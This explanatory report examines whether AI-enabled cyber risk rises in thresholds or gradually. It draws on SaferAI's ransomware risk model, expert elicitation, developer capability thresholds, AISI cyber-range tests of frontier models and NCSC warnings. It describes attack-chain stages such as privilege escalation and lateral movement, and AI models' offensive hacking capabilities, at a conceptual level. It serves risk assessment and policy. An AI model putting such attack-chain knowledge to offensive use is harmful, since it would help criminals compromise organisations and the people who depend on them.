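# Threshold effects in AI-enabled cyber risk as model capability rises

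## Attack chains, risk factors and what counts as a threshold

AI-enabled cyber risk is the harm that attackers may do, with the help of AI, to computer systems and the people and firms that depend on them. AI can raise that harm by bringing in more attackers, letting each of them try more often, making an attempt more likely to succeed, or making a success more damaging to the victim. How much each factor matters may depend on how capable the AI models are. A model that can write a convincing email but cannot operate inside a network helps mainly at the start of an attack, while a more capable one may help throughout. A threshold effect is a large change in risk, or in which factor drives it, over a small change in model capability.

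*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases that the AI developer Anthropic uncovered in 2025. Early in the year, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in one month. By November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group that used AI for 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in an espionage campaign, including moving between machines inside the victims' networks. It is hard to tell from two cases whether the change between them was sudden or gradual. To find out, one has to break an attack into its parts and examine how each part changes as models improve.

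### How an intrusion proceeds

Serious attacks usually involve a series of steps, called an attack chain. To hold a company's data to ransom, for example, an attacker has to get in, run software there, obtain enough permissions to do damage, find the valuable data, reach the machines that hold it, copy it out and lock the originals. These steps are usually described using terms from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. ATT&CK sorts behaviour into tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage, and techniques, which are methods of reaching those goals. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the catalogue for business networks has had 15 tactics since April 2026, when MITRE split the tactic for evading defences in two. Work from 2025 uses the older list of 14.

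Initial access is the tactic of gaining a first foothold in the target's systems, often just one machine or user account. Privilege escalation means gaining higher permissions on systems the attacker has already entered. Intruders can often get in and look around as an ordinary user but need something like an administrator's rights to carry out their plan, according to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Lateral movement means moving from one compromised machine to others in the same network. Attackers do this because the first machine they enter is seldom the one they want. MITRE notes that reaching the real objective often means going through several systems and accounts.

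Attackers skip some of the tactics, repeat others and take them in varying order, as Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. An intruder may raise their privileges on one machine, move to a second, and have to raise them again there.

### The risk formula

Murray and colleagues, a team led from the research organisation SaferAI, turn this description into an estimate of yearly harm by multiplying four quantities, or risk factors:

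yearly risk = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The unit is US dollars of economic damage, so the formula leaves out physical and psychological harm. Its first two factors measure the volume of attacks. The third contains the attack chain, because the probability of success is itself a product with one term for each tactic the attacker needs:

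P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step n, given all earlier steps)

Each probability is conditional on success at the earlier steps. A 65 percent chance of lateral movement is the chance for an attacker who has already got in and gained high permissions, and it would be much lower for one who had not. Multiplying the terms therefore does not require the steps to be independent. In practice, the team asked its experts for the chance of success at each step given success at the step before.

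The formula rests on two strong simplifications, which Murray and colleagues acknowledge. Each step either succeeds or fails, and the attacker must succeed at every one. Real attacks can partly succeed. A ransomware group that cannot move beyond the first machine can still encrypt that machine, and a group that fails to copy any data out can still lock the files. The SaferAI team counts both as failures, reasoning that a victim who has lost little will feel little pressure to pay. That is defensible when the aim is a ransom, but it makes attacks look more fragile than they are. Because the formula also treats failure at any one step as failure of the whole attack, a neglected step could matter a great deal.

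### A baseline for ransomware against a small firm

The SaferAI team built nine such risk models and published one in full. It covers ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. The targets are firms with 75 to 250 employees and yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million. The attackers are groups of about ten criminals who use ransomware supplied by a larger gang and get in through unpatched, internet-facing software. They steal the data as well as encrypting it and threaten to publish it, a tactic called double extortion.

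Security analysts grade such operations by operational capacity, on a scale from OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the scale from an earlier report by the research institute RAND. OC1 is an amateur with several days and up to $1,000, and OC5 is a state's top-priority operation with 1,000 specialists, years of time and up to $1 billion. The ransomware groups belong at OC3, which covers roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. OC2 is a lone professional, and OC4 is a hundred-person state operation.

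The published figures are a baseline that assumes attackers get no real help from AI. Murray and colleagues drew them from police and government reports, security vendors' surveys and past cases, and had an expert review the result. Of the 14 tactics then in the catalogue, they treated scouting for targets and assembling tools as certain to succeed, because both happen before an attempt begins and the defender can do little about either. They left out three more: keeping a lasting presence in the network, which a fast-moving group can do without, and evading defences and stealing passwords, which they had already allowed for in their estimates for other steps. That leaves nine steps at which an attempt can fail.

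| Step | What the attacker must do | Most likely chance of success | 5th to 95th percentile | Attempts left, out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Gain a first foothold | 60% | 25–90% | 1,200 |
| Execution | Get malicious code to run | 50% | 20–90% | 600 |
| Privilege escalation | Gain higher permissions | 70% | 25–90% | 420 |
| Discovery | Find the valuable systems and data | 85% | 70–95% | 357 |
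| Lateral movement | Take control of further machines | 65% | 50–80% | 232 |
| Collection | Gather the sensitive data | 90% | 75–95% | 209 |
| Command and control | Keep contact with the compromised machines | 90% | 80–100% | 188 |
| Exfiltration | Copy the data out of the network | 85% | 70–90% | 160 |
| Impact | Encrypt files and disrupt operations | 80% | 60–90% | 128 |

Multiplying the most likely success rates for the nine steps gives an overall success rate of about 6.4 percent. No step is very hard, and five of the nine succeed at least 80 percent of the time, yet about 15 of every 16 attempts fail. Ten groups making 200 attempts each per year make 2,000 attempts, of which about 128 succeed. At roughly $0.8 million per success, the yearly harm is about $102 million.

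The three factors outside the chain are rougher estimates than the step values. To count the attackers, Murray and colleagues began with an estimated 700 affiliates, the individuals and groups that carry out attacks with a larger gang's ransomware. They estimated that about 200 of these were groups of the right size and skill, that 80 of those attacked firms of this kind, and that 32 of the 80 used double extortion. Because around 29 percent of intrusions start from a software flaw, they reduced the count to ten groups, with a plausible range from one to 40.

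The team had three estimates of the number of attempts per year. The first was a ceiling of about 150, based on staffing, because privilege escalation and lateral movement need a person at the keyboard. The second was 350, worked backwards from the successes of known affiliates. The third was 400, based on a guess at how often a gang must get paid to stay motivated. The team settled on 200, giving the staffing figure the most weight. Both higher figures assume that about one attempt in ten succeeds, so the estimate of attempts is not fully independent of the estimate of success.

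Damage per successful attack is about $650,000 in recovery costs plus $165,000 in ransom. The ransom figure is an average over all victims, including those who refuse to pay. About 30 percent pay, with an average payment of $550,000. Refusing to pay therefore lowers the damage but doesn't affect the 6.4 percent, which measures only technical success.

Murray and colleagues offer a check on the total. Their figures imply about $20 million a year in ransoms for the ten groups. If every other affiliate earned at the same rate per person, ransoms worldwide would come to about $600 million. That is reassuringly close, for an estimate of this kind, to the $813 million that the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. But ransoms make up only a fifth of the damage in the example, and the check is a weak test of the individual factors, because twice as many attempts with half the chance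 of success would give the same total. Judging which factor matters most requires knowing the split between factors, for which the evidence is thin.

The uncertainty within the chain is also large. About one attempt in a thousand would succeed if every step were at the low end of its range, and more than four in ten if every step were at the high end. Neither extreme is likely, since the errors would all have to run in the same direction, but modest uncertainty about single steps compounds quickly. The $102 million figure is also not strictly an expected loss, because a product of most likely values generally differs from the average when the ranges are lopsided. The team therefore ran simulations over the full ranges to estimate what AI changes. The baseline is best used as a fixed point for comparison, because a ratio to it can be informative even if the dollar figure is not. Uplift is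 the ratio of a factor, or of total risk, with AI to its value in the baseline.

### Three meanings of "threshold effect"

People who say that AI cyber risk has a threshold may mean quite different events. Hypothetical changes to the baseline's numbers help to distinguish them.

One possible threshold is a jump in a single factor's curve. Suppose the chance of lateral movement stays at 65 percent through several generations of AI models, then rises to 90 percent with the next. Anyone testing models on that step alone would see a sharp break. The chance that a whole attack succeeds would rise from 6.4 to 8.8 percent, and yearly harm from $102 million to about $142 million. Someone looking only at small firms' losses might miss this increase, because ransom payments and recovery costs vary so much from year to year.

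A change of bottleneck is a different event. The bottleneck is the step with the highest failure rate among the attacks that reach it. Counting total failures instead would make the earliest steps look worst merely because every attempt passes through them. In the baseline, the bottleneck is execution, where half of the attacks that reach it fail. If AI gradually raises success rates at the early steps to 80 percent for initial access, 75 percent for execution and 80 percent for privilege escalation, lateral movement becomes the bottleneck, although its own success rate has not changed. Harm rises to about $234 million without a sudden jump. Lateral movement now offers the most room for further increases in harm, so it is the capability an evaluator would most want to watch.

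A jump in total risk, the event that matters most to victims, does not need a dramatic change in any one factor. If a new model doubled the number of groups, the attempts each makes and the chance of success, harm would grow eightfold, to more than $800 million. An evaluator who measured each factor separately and worried only about changes of tenfold or more would miss this rise. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that a capability can be below the level of concern when evaluated alone but above it in combination with another.

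Evidence for one of these events is not evidence for the others. Scores on a test of lateral movement may rise steeply without a jump in losses, and the bottleneck may move even while losses rise steadily.

All three also depend on what counts as a small change in capability. Researchers can't measure capability directly, so they infer the value of a risk factor from risk indicators, which are measurable quantities such as benchmark scores. The SaferAI team placed AI models on a scale according to the hardest benchmark task they could solve. On Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, it ranked difficulty by how long the fastest human team had needed. A curve that is smooth on such a scale can jump when plotted against time, if one new release moves several tasks up the scale at once, so a claim about a threshold effect needs to specify the scale.

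### Capability thresholds in safety policies

AI developers also use "threshold" in another sense: a capability threshold is a level of ability, named in a company's or regulator's policy, that triggers safeguards. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and these have served as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union.

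OpenAI's version has two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. As Jackson and colleagues summarise them, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating attacks from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. One way to reach Critical is to find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human intervention. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model at High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on July 9, rated all three models in that family High in cybersecurity. On September 3 the company released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes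 as its first model to reach Critical.

OpenAI's classification alone does not show whether cyber risk jumped in those eight weeks. It reflects OpenAI's judgement of what the model can do with the right tools and access. Harm also depends on who gets that access, what they attempt and how well their targets defend themselves, and OpenAI strengthened its protections against misuse with the same release. Risk could jump even if no leading developer crossed a new line. For example, if a freely downloadable model reached a level that the leading developers had passed a year earlier, the number of attackers could grow quickly.

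Capability thresholds are also decisions that companies make and revise. The table of industry thresholds that Jackson and colleagues published in January 2026 cites version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. Such revisions don't change where a threshold effect occurs, if there is one.

Murray and colleagues object to using capability thresholds in place of risk thresholds. They argue that a developer who measures only capability cannot know how much a safeguard reduces risk or whether it is enough, and tends to treat each capability in isolation. They would prefer limits on expected harm, like the American aviation rule that failures preventing continued safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Some industry thresholds already take harm into account. Google's critical level for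 cyber capability refers to additional expected harm at severe scale, and Jackson and colleagues note that Meta ties its thresholds to outcomes and threat scenarios. However, they find that most industry thresholds are not grounded in specific threat models. Without that grounding, there is little reason to expect a policy's threshold to match the point where actual harm starts to rise faster.

There are three main views of how cyber risk changes as AI models become more capable. The first is that risk crosses thresholds, so an attack step or risk factor that AI barely affects today can determine the outcome once models improve. The second is that risk rises gradually, because attackers gain a little at many steps and take time to put each gain to use. The third is that factors outside the model limit risk, such as the number and motives of attackers and how defenders build their networks,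 so a far more capable model would not necessarily cause far more harm.

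## The view that minor factors can become decisive

People who expect threshold effects argue that a factor's weight today is a poor guide to its weight with a better model. An AI model may be no use at a step of an attack until it can do most of the work, and then it may help a great deal. Anyone who ranked the steps before that point would put this one near the bottom, and would be watching the wrong part of the attack when the next model arrived. The most detailed support for this view comes from the nine risk models that Murray and colleagues built at SaferAI, one of which starts from the ransomware baseline.

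### How SaferAI estimated the effect of AI

The nine scenarios range from attacks by a lone amateur to attacks by a leading state's best cyber unit. The team chose them by combining types of attacker, target and attack, then keeping the combinations that were realistic, common in the past and likely to gain something from AI. The results therefore leave out attacks where the team expected AI to make no difference.

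For each scenario, the team compared three levels of AI capability: the baseline, the best AI of late 2025, and saturation, the point at which a model solves every task in two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench is a set of security puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. At the late-2025 level, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55 percent of the Cybench tasks it attempted, and the best BountyBench agent the team knew of, which ran on OpenAI's o3, had solved 12.5 percent. For the two higher levels, the team assumed that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't improve their defences in response, both of which raise the estimates.

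No data connect a benchmark score to the success rate of real attacks, so the team relied on expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting numerical judgements. It invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They considered a single scenario, ransomware against a small firm. Each expert made 50 estimates, covering ten risk factors at five levels of AI capability, where each level meant the AI could solve every task up to a given difficulty. Each estimate included a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts first worked alone, then discussed their answers in an online workshop, then estimated again.

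To keep the task manageable, the team didn't ask about steps that already succeed at least 85 percent of the time. In this scenario, those steps are discovery, collection, command and control, and exfiltration. The human study therefore could not find a threshold at any of them, although their success rates also have the least room to rise.

Repeating the exercise for all nine scenarios would have taken far more expert time than the team had, so the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as each of five simulated experts, such as a malware analyst or a specialist in network defence. The simulated experts made one round of estimates, because a second round had not changed the quality of the estimates much in early trials. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

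The two groups' answers can be compared on the ransomware scenario. The simulated probabilities differed from the human ones by 6 percent on average and never by more than 15 percent. The simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70 percent. Because these gaps multiply, the human panel's estimate of the rise in total risk was in places more than ten times the simulated one. The results for the other eight scenarios therefore depend on a language model's estimates of how useful language models are to criminals, and those estimates were probably on the low side.

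To combine the answers, the team fitted a probability curve to each one and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values many times to estimate the spread of outcomes. Each draw picks one expert, takes a value for every factor from that expert's curves and multiplies those values. Because each draw uses only one expert's answers, the final spread reflects disagreement about the whole attack as well as about single steps.

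### Results across the nine scenarios

| Scenario | Attacker | Estimated yearly harm with late-2025 AI, against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud through deceptive emails | Lone amateur (OC1) | Higher, with the largest rise of the nine |
| Data theft using purchased passwords | One to three people (OC2) | Higher |
| Stealing and selling access to networks | One to three people (OC2) | Higher |
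| Flooding a service with traffic | About ten professionals (OC3) | Higher |
| Ransomware against a small firm | About ten professionals (OC3) | Higher |
| Ransomware against a large firm | About ten professionals (OC3) | Lower |
| Sabotage of a mid-sized power utility | State team (OC4) | Higher |
| Sabotage of a major power utility | State team (OC4) | Higher |
| Espionage against a weapons maker | Top-priority state unit (OC5) | Lower |

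Late-2025 AI raised the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues give two reasons why it did not rise in the other two. The simulated experts thought that the AI tools of the time would sometimes slow down or mislead skilled attackers. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average even if nobody thinks the risk has changed. The second reason is a fault in the method, so the apparent fall in espionage risk deserves little weight.

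The estimates rose again between late-2025 AI and AI that had saturated the benchmarks. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often mentioned "certain narrow bottlenecks, which, once surpassed, will create much greater offensive capabilities". The clearest example is the attack on a major power utility. The simulated experts consistently wrote that late-2025 AI could not give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits, the programs that take advantage of software flaws. They thought the more capable AI probably could, so they raised the chance of success. The number of groups attacking major utilities, relative to smaller ones, also grew mainly between these two capability levels. The ransomware scenarios had no such pattern, and few additional groups moved on to large firms.

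This is the simplest form of the threshold argument, but the headline comparison has only two points above the baseline. That is enough to show that a large change lies somewhere between them, but not that the change is sudden.

The team also asked which factors were responsible for the uplift. It divided the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory for splitting a joint result fairly among the contributors. The four factors multiply, so taking logarithms turns their product into a sum, and the calculation reduces to a short formula:

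attribution share of a factor = log(uplift of that factor) ÷ sum of the sizes of log(uplift) for all factors

If AI doubled the number of attackers, raised the damage per successful attack by 41 percent and changed nothing else, the number of attackers would account for two-thirds of the increase in risk and the damage per successful attack for one-third. A factor that AI reduces has a negative share.

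None of the four factors contributed most in every scenario, and one that accounted for most of the change in one scenario could have a negligible or negative effect in another. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, because the simulated experts expected more frequent attacks to attract the police and require infrastructure the groups lacked. The four factors' shares of the change were more even at saturation than with late-2025 AI.

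One would expect that levelling if factors that AI barely affects at first catch up later, but it does not prove that they do. The shares must add up to 100 percent, so one factor's share can grow merely because another has stopped improving.

### Lateral movement and the moving bottleneck

The human panel's estimates for ransomware support this view most directly. The panel estimated that, with late-2025 AI, most of the increase in an attack's chance of success came from privilege escalation and little came from lateral movement. At saturation, the contributions were more even, and lateral movement contributed meaningfully. The SaferAI team took this as a sign that improving AI may cross critical thresholds at steps it does not yet help with much. A security team that had planned its defences around the late-2025 estimates would have had little reason to prioritise lateral movement.

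The bottleneck moved as well. To find it, the team used a measure called normalised surprisal, which gives each step a weight according to how unlikely success there is:

weight of a step = log P(step) ÷ log P(success)

A step that always succeeds has a weight of zero, and the weights of all the steps add up to one. For attackers without AI, privilege escalation was a greater obstacle than lateral movement, but with late-2025 AI the order reversed. Initial access was the second-largest obstacle in both cases but mattered less at saturation, when privilege escalation and lateral movement were comparatively harder.

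A small gain in one step's success rate is enough to reverse the order of privilege escalation and lateral movement, because the two start close together. In the published baseline, the most likely success rates are 70 percent for privilege escalation and 65 percent for lateral movement, which would make lateral movement the harder step from the start. The team probably used averages instead. The plausible range for privilege escalation runs from 25 to 90 percent, and its long lower end pulls the average down to about 62 percent, just below the average of about 64 percent for lateral movement.

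Murray and colleagues' results for the other scenarios complicate this account further. Their summary lists the three tactics to which AI gives the most uplift: execution, impact and initial access. Their results section adds lateral movement and privilege escalation, and ranks all five highest both for late-2025 AI and at saturation. If the longer list is right, lateral movement was already an important contributor in some scenarios and did not need a better model to become one.

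The simulated experts did not reproduce the late rise of lateral movement in the ransomware scenario either. Their most likely value for the step was 70 percent with late-2025 AI and 71 percent at saturation. The finding therefore comes from nine people's judgement of one kind of attack. The choice of benchmark may also have affected the finding. The team tied lateral movement to Cybench and privilege escalation to BountyBench, and the experts' estimates rose more steeply on BountyBench regardless of the step.

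### The shape of the curves

The workshop between the two rounds of estimates gives a better idea of whether the experts expected sudden changes. They discussed how the chance of success at each step would grow as the AI solved harder tasks, and they did not expect the same pattern at every step.

Initial access had the clearest threshold. As AI capability rose, the estimates stayed flat, then jumped, then levelled off. The experts agreed that an AI limited to the easier BountyBench tasks would hardly help. The harder tasks involve exploiting flaws that would, by definition, let an intruder in, so an AI that could solve them might bring the chance of success close to 100 percent, leaving little room for further increases.

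The curve for impact, the final step of encrypting files and disrupting operations, began flat and then rose steeply. The experts thought this step depended more on planning and combining known methods than on specialist knowledge, so they expected AI to help once it could reason for a long time. Some put the chance of success near 100 percent for the hardest tasks. An attacker who had come that far with such a capable AI would know the victim's systems well, and only good backups or strong protection on individual machines could stop the attack. But the baseline for impact is already 80 percent, so even certain success at this step would raise the total by only a quarter.

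Execution rose more smoothly. Some experts expected AI to help weaker groups first, and stronger ones only when it could solve harder tasks. That could plausibly explain a gradual curve even if every group has its own threshold, because the groups would cross their thresholds at different times and the average would hide each jump.

Estimates for privilege escalation rose slightly and roughly in a straight line, although the experts disagreed widely about the harder tasks. One argument for a small effect was that success depends on how the victim has set up its systems, so AI would add little unless it could find previously unknown flaws. The ability to find such flaws is therefore a possible threshold, beyond which the straight line might not continue. Estimates for lateral movement were far apart and followed no common shape. They were hard to average, partly because an intruder can move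 between systems either by exploiting software flaws or by deceiving people. The experts thought that even a fairly weak AI could help with deception, but that only a strong one could help with exploiting flaws.

The panel expected thresholds most clearly at initial access and impact. It did not agree on a jump in the curve for either privilege escalation or lateral movement, the two steps in the team's main example. Lateral movement's growing share at saturation is as consistent with a slow climb as with a threshold.

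The curves are also rough, because each has five unevenly spaced points. The experts saw five BountyBench tasks, which ranked 3rd, 16th, 31st, 42nd and 47th in difficulty out of 47. The team based this ranking largely on language models' judgements. A jump between two neighbouring points may partly reflect the gap in difficulty between the two tasks. Murray and colleagues add that the experts saw all the task descriptions together, which may have encouraged them to give steadily rising answers. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder task, which makes no sense if the AI can solve the easier tasks too.

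### The British government's "major step change"

A year after the SaferAI forecasts, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, announced that a threshold of this kind had arrived. Its statement by Peter Haigh, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on December 1, declares that progress in leading AI models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), a news report on the statement, the agency considers any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, and it advises organisations to look again at risks they had accepted as manageable. In practice, the threshold view means that an organisation's risk can change a great deal even when its own systems have not changed.

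The NCSC's main evidence is a test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that evaluates advanced AI models. AISI runs cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes a network split into separate parts for office work, administration and research, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on the machines. AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative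 control of the research systems.

AISI tested three OpenAI models from the second half of 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and a twelfth stopped early because of a fault in the test equipment. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. OpenAI had rated the GPT-5.6 family High for cybersecurity in July and GPT-6 Astra Critical in September, so the company's assessment and the government's test both show a break between the same two generations.

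AISI's evaluators spent five months building Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer", as Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The successful models formed hypotheses about the systems they faced, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. This kind of research ability could help at almost every step in the attack chain without being a step itself, which makes it a good candidate for a capability that shifts several factors at once.

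The sharpest break in the evidence for this view occurred within one product line, which went from failing every attempt to succeeding at every one. Part of that sharpness comes from pass-or-fail scoring, which counts a model that gets most of the way through a range the same as one that never starts. Small gains at each step also compound over a long chain. An attacker who succeeds 80 percent of the time at each of 20 steps will finish about one attempt in 100, while one who succeeds 99 percent of the time at each step will finish about four in five. Measures that are not pass-or-fail suggest fast but continuous improvement. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

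The test also left out much of what a real intruder would face. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and no security staff were watching the network or responding to alarms. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services, and its software lacked the most recent security updates. AISI had meant the models to break into an outer machine first and work inwards, but an error in the range's setup let them reach internal systems directly. Zero Energy is therefore weaker evidence about initial access and lateral movement than about what a model can do against a well-protected system it can already reach.

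The NCSC acknowledges these limits and warns against reading the results as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". But it thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British companies' networks, particularly those that fall short of the government's recommended security standards, although it expects such attacks to be detectable. AISI regards its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better supporting software, larger budgets or a human guide could improve on them.

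Wider access to capable models may cause a second sudden rise in risk later. AISI estimates that freely downloadable models are four to six months behind the leading ones, and on that basis the NCSC expects them to reach comparable ability during 2027. Users can remove the safeguards from such models, so any criminal group would have conditions that AISI had to create for its test. The number of capable attackers is the factor most likely to jump at that point.

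### Other supporters, and the first signs in real attacks

The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, expected an abrupt change before the NCSC did. In June 2026 it warned that leading AI models could transform cyber attack and defence within months rather than years. New Zealand's cyber agency, in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, expects these models to change the threat to organisations considerably. It cites Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview can find previously unknown flaws in software and turn them into working attacks. SaferAI's simulated experts had said that late-2025 AI could not help much with sophisticated exploits, and its human panel had said that AI would become useful for privilege escalation once it could discover unknown flaws. If Anthropic's description is right, AI overcame at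 least one of the narrow bottlenecks within months of SaferAI's study.

In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, as saying that the danger comes from weaknesses organisations have tolerated for too long, rather than from new ways of attacking. Attackers can now find and exploit these weaknesses "at a scale that was once unimaginable", he says. An old flaw in an obscure system may have done no harm for years because no attacker had the time to look for it. When searching takes little time, the same flaw can decide whether an attack succeeds.

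Evidence from real attacks arrived more slowly than evidence from tests. In September, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), software makers had been issuing security updates at record rates since the Five Eyes warning, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Officials said much the same in early November. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, affecting organisations in several sectors. That the official account changed within a month suggests such attacks take time to appear in the agency's reports, so a lack of recorded incidents soon after a new model's release is weak evidence that no attacks have happened.

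The timing of the rise in AI-driven attacks fits the threshold view better than the details of the attacks do. Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that the attackers were using cheap open models, or illegally resold access to commercial ones, together with software that security professionals had written to test defences. The NCSC found that they exploited no new weaknesses and that their tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, but AI did give them speed, scale, persistence and lower costs. This agrees with the agency's annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), in which it expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient but not to change their goals.

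Those gains are mainly in the volume of attacks, through either more attackers or more attempts by each. The NCSC's account does not separate the two. If much of the rise comes from existing groups attacking more often, attempts per attacker will have been the first minor factor to become important in practice, although SaferAI's simulated experts did not rank it first in any scenario.

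## The view that risk rises gradually

The AI-assisted attacks that British officials recorded in autumn 2026 were faster and cheaper but not new in kind, so they also fit a simpler account in which risk rises without jumps. On this view, better models add a little skill at many steps of an attack, and criminals put each gain to use at different times, so total harm rises smoothly, though perhaps steeply. Anyone who holds this view has to explain the sharp break between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on AISI's hardest cyber range, and the usual explanation starts with how the range is scored.

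### How scoring can make steady progress look sudden

Suppose a simulated attack has 20 steps and a model passes only if it completes them all. If the model is equally reliable at every step, and one failure ends the run, then:

P(pass) = (reliability per step)^20

| Reliability per step | Average steps completed before a failure | Runs that complete all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 1.2% |
| 85% | 5.4 | 3.9% |
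| 90% | 7.9 | 12% |
| 95% | 12.2 | 36% |
| 99% | 18.0 | 82% |

Raising reliability from 80 to 95 percent, an increase of less than a fifth, triples average progress and increases completed runs about thirtyfold. An evaluator who gave each model ten runs would most likely see no passes at 80 or 85 percent and three or four at 95 percent, so the ability would seem to have appeared suddenly.

Something like this happened with The Last Ones, AISI's earlier 32-step range. In AISI's first results, summarised in Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Claude Mythos Preview completed 22. The average rose by a little over a third, but the share of runs that completed every step rose from none to three in ten.

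Researchers had this argument about language models in general before it reached cybersecurity. By 2022 some had described "emergent abilities", which small models lack, large ones have, and nobody could predict by extrapolating from the small ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that these jumps in ability came mainly from the choice of measure. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If its chance of getting each token right improves smoothly, its chance of getting a whole answer right rises as the table shows.

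Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored. They had OpenAI's GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. The larger models seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly when each answer was marked right or wrong, but improvement was smooth when the researchers� counted how many tokens in the same answers were wrong. With more test questions, they also found that even the smallest models did better than chance, which a shorter test had been too coarse to detect. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities that other researchers had listed appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. Schaeffer and colleagues also used a harsh enough measure to produce a jump in image models that had never shown one.

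Later work suggests that some jumps are real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked the probability that models gave to the correct answer on multiple-choice exams during training, a continuous measure. Performance still began to rise sharply only once the model's error at predicting text had fallen below a certain point. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models to do addition from many random starting points, and the results fell into two clusters, even on a continuous measure. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), several continuous measures of a model's output changed abruptly at the same moment.

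The statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps is also disputed. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of four models of increasing size that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent. That series would fall below the statistic's cut-off for an emergent ability, although most people would call the last step a jump.

None of these studies tested hacking, but they imply that a jump in a pass-or-fail score on a cyber test is poor evidence of a jump in skill until someone has checked a finer measure. The 20-step example is also limited because it assumes every step is equally hard. If 19 steps are easy and one is hard, the pass rate depends mostly on the hard step, and a sudden improvement at that step would cause a sudden rise in the success rate of the whole attack.

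### Averaging over attackers and targets

Total risk can rise gradually even if every attacker faces a sharp threshold against every target. In a simple example, there are three kinds of criminal group (skilled, middling and weak) and three kinds of firm (poorly, moderately and well defended), all equally common. A skilled group needs a level 1 model to break into a poorly defended firm. Each step down in the group's skill, or up in the firm's defences, requires a model one level better. An attack always succeeds if the model is at or above the required level, and always fails otherwise.

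| Model level | Pairings of group and firm that succeed | Share of attacks that succeed | Share of maximum damage, if well-defended firms lose ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 9 | 11% | 3% |
| 2 | 3 of 9 | 33% | 8% |
| 3 | 6 of 9 | 67% | 42% |
| 4 | 8 of 9 | 89% | 72% |
| 5 | 9 of 9 | 100% | 100% |

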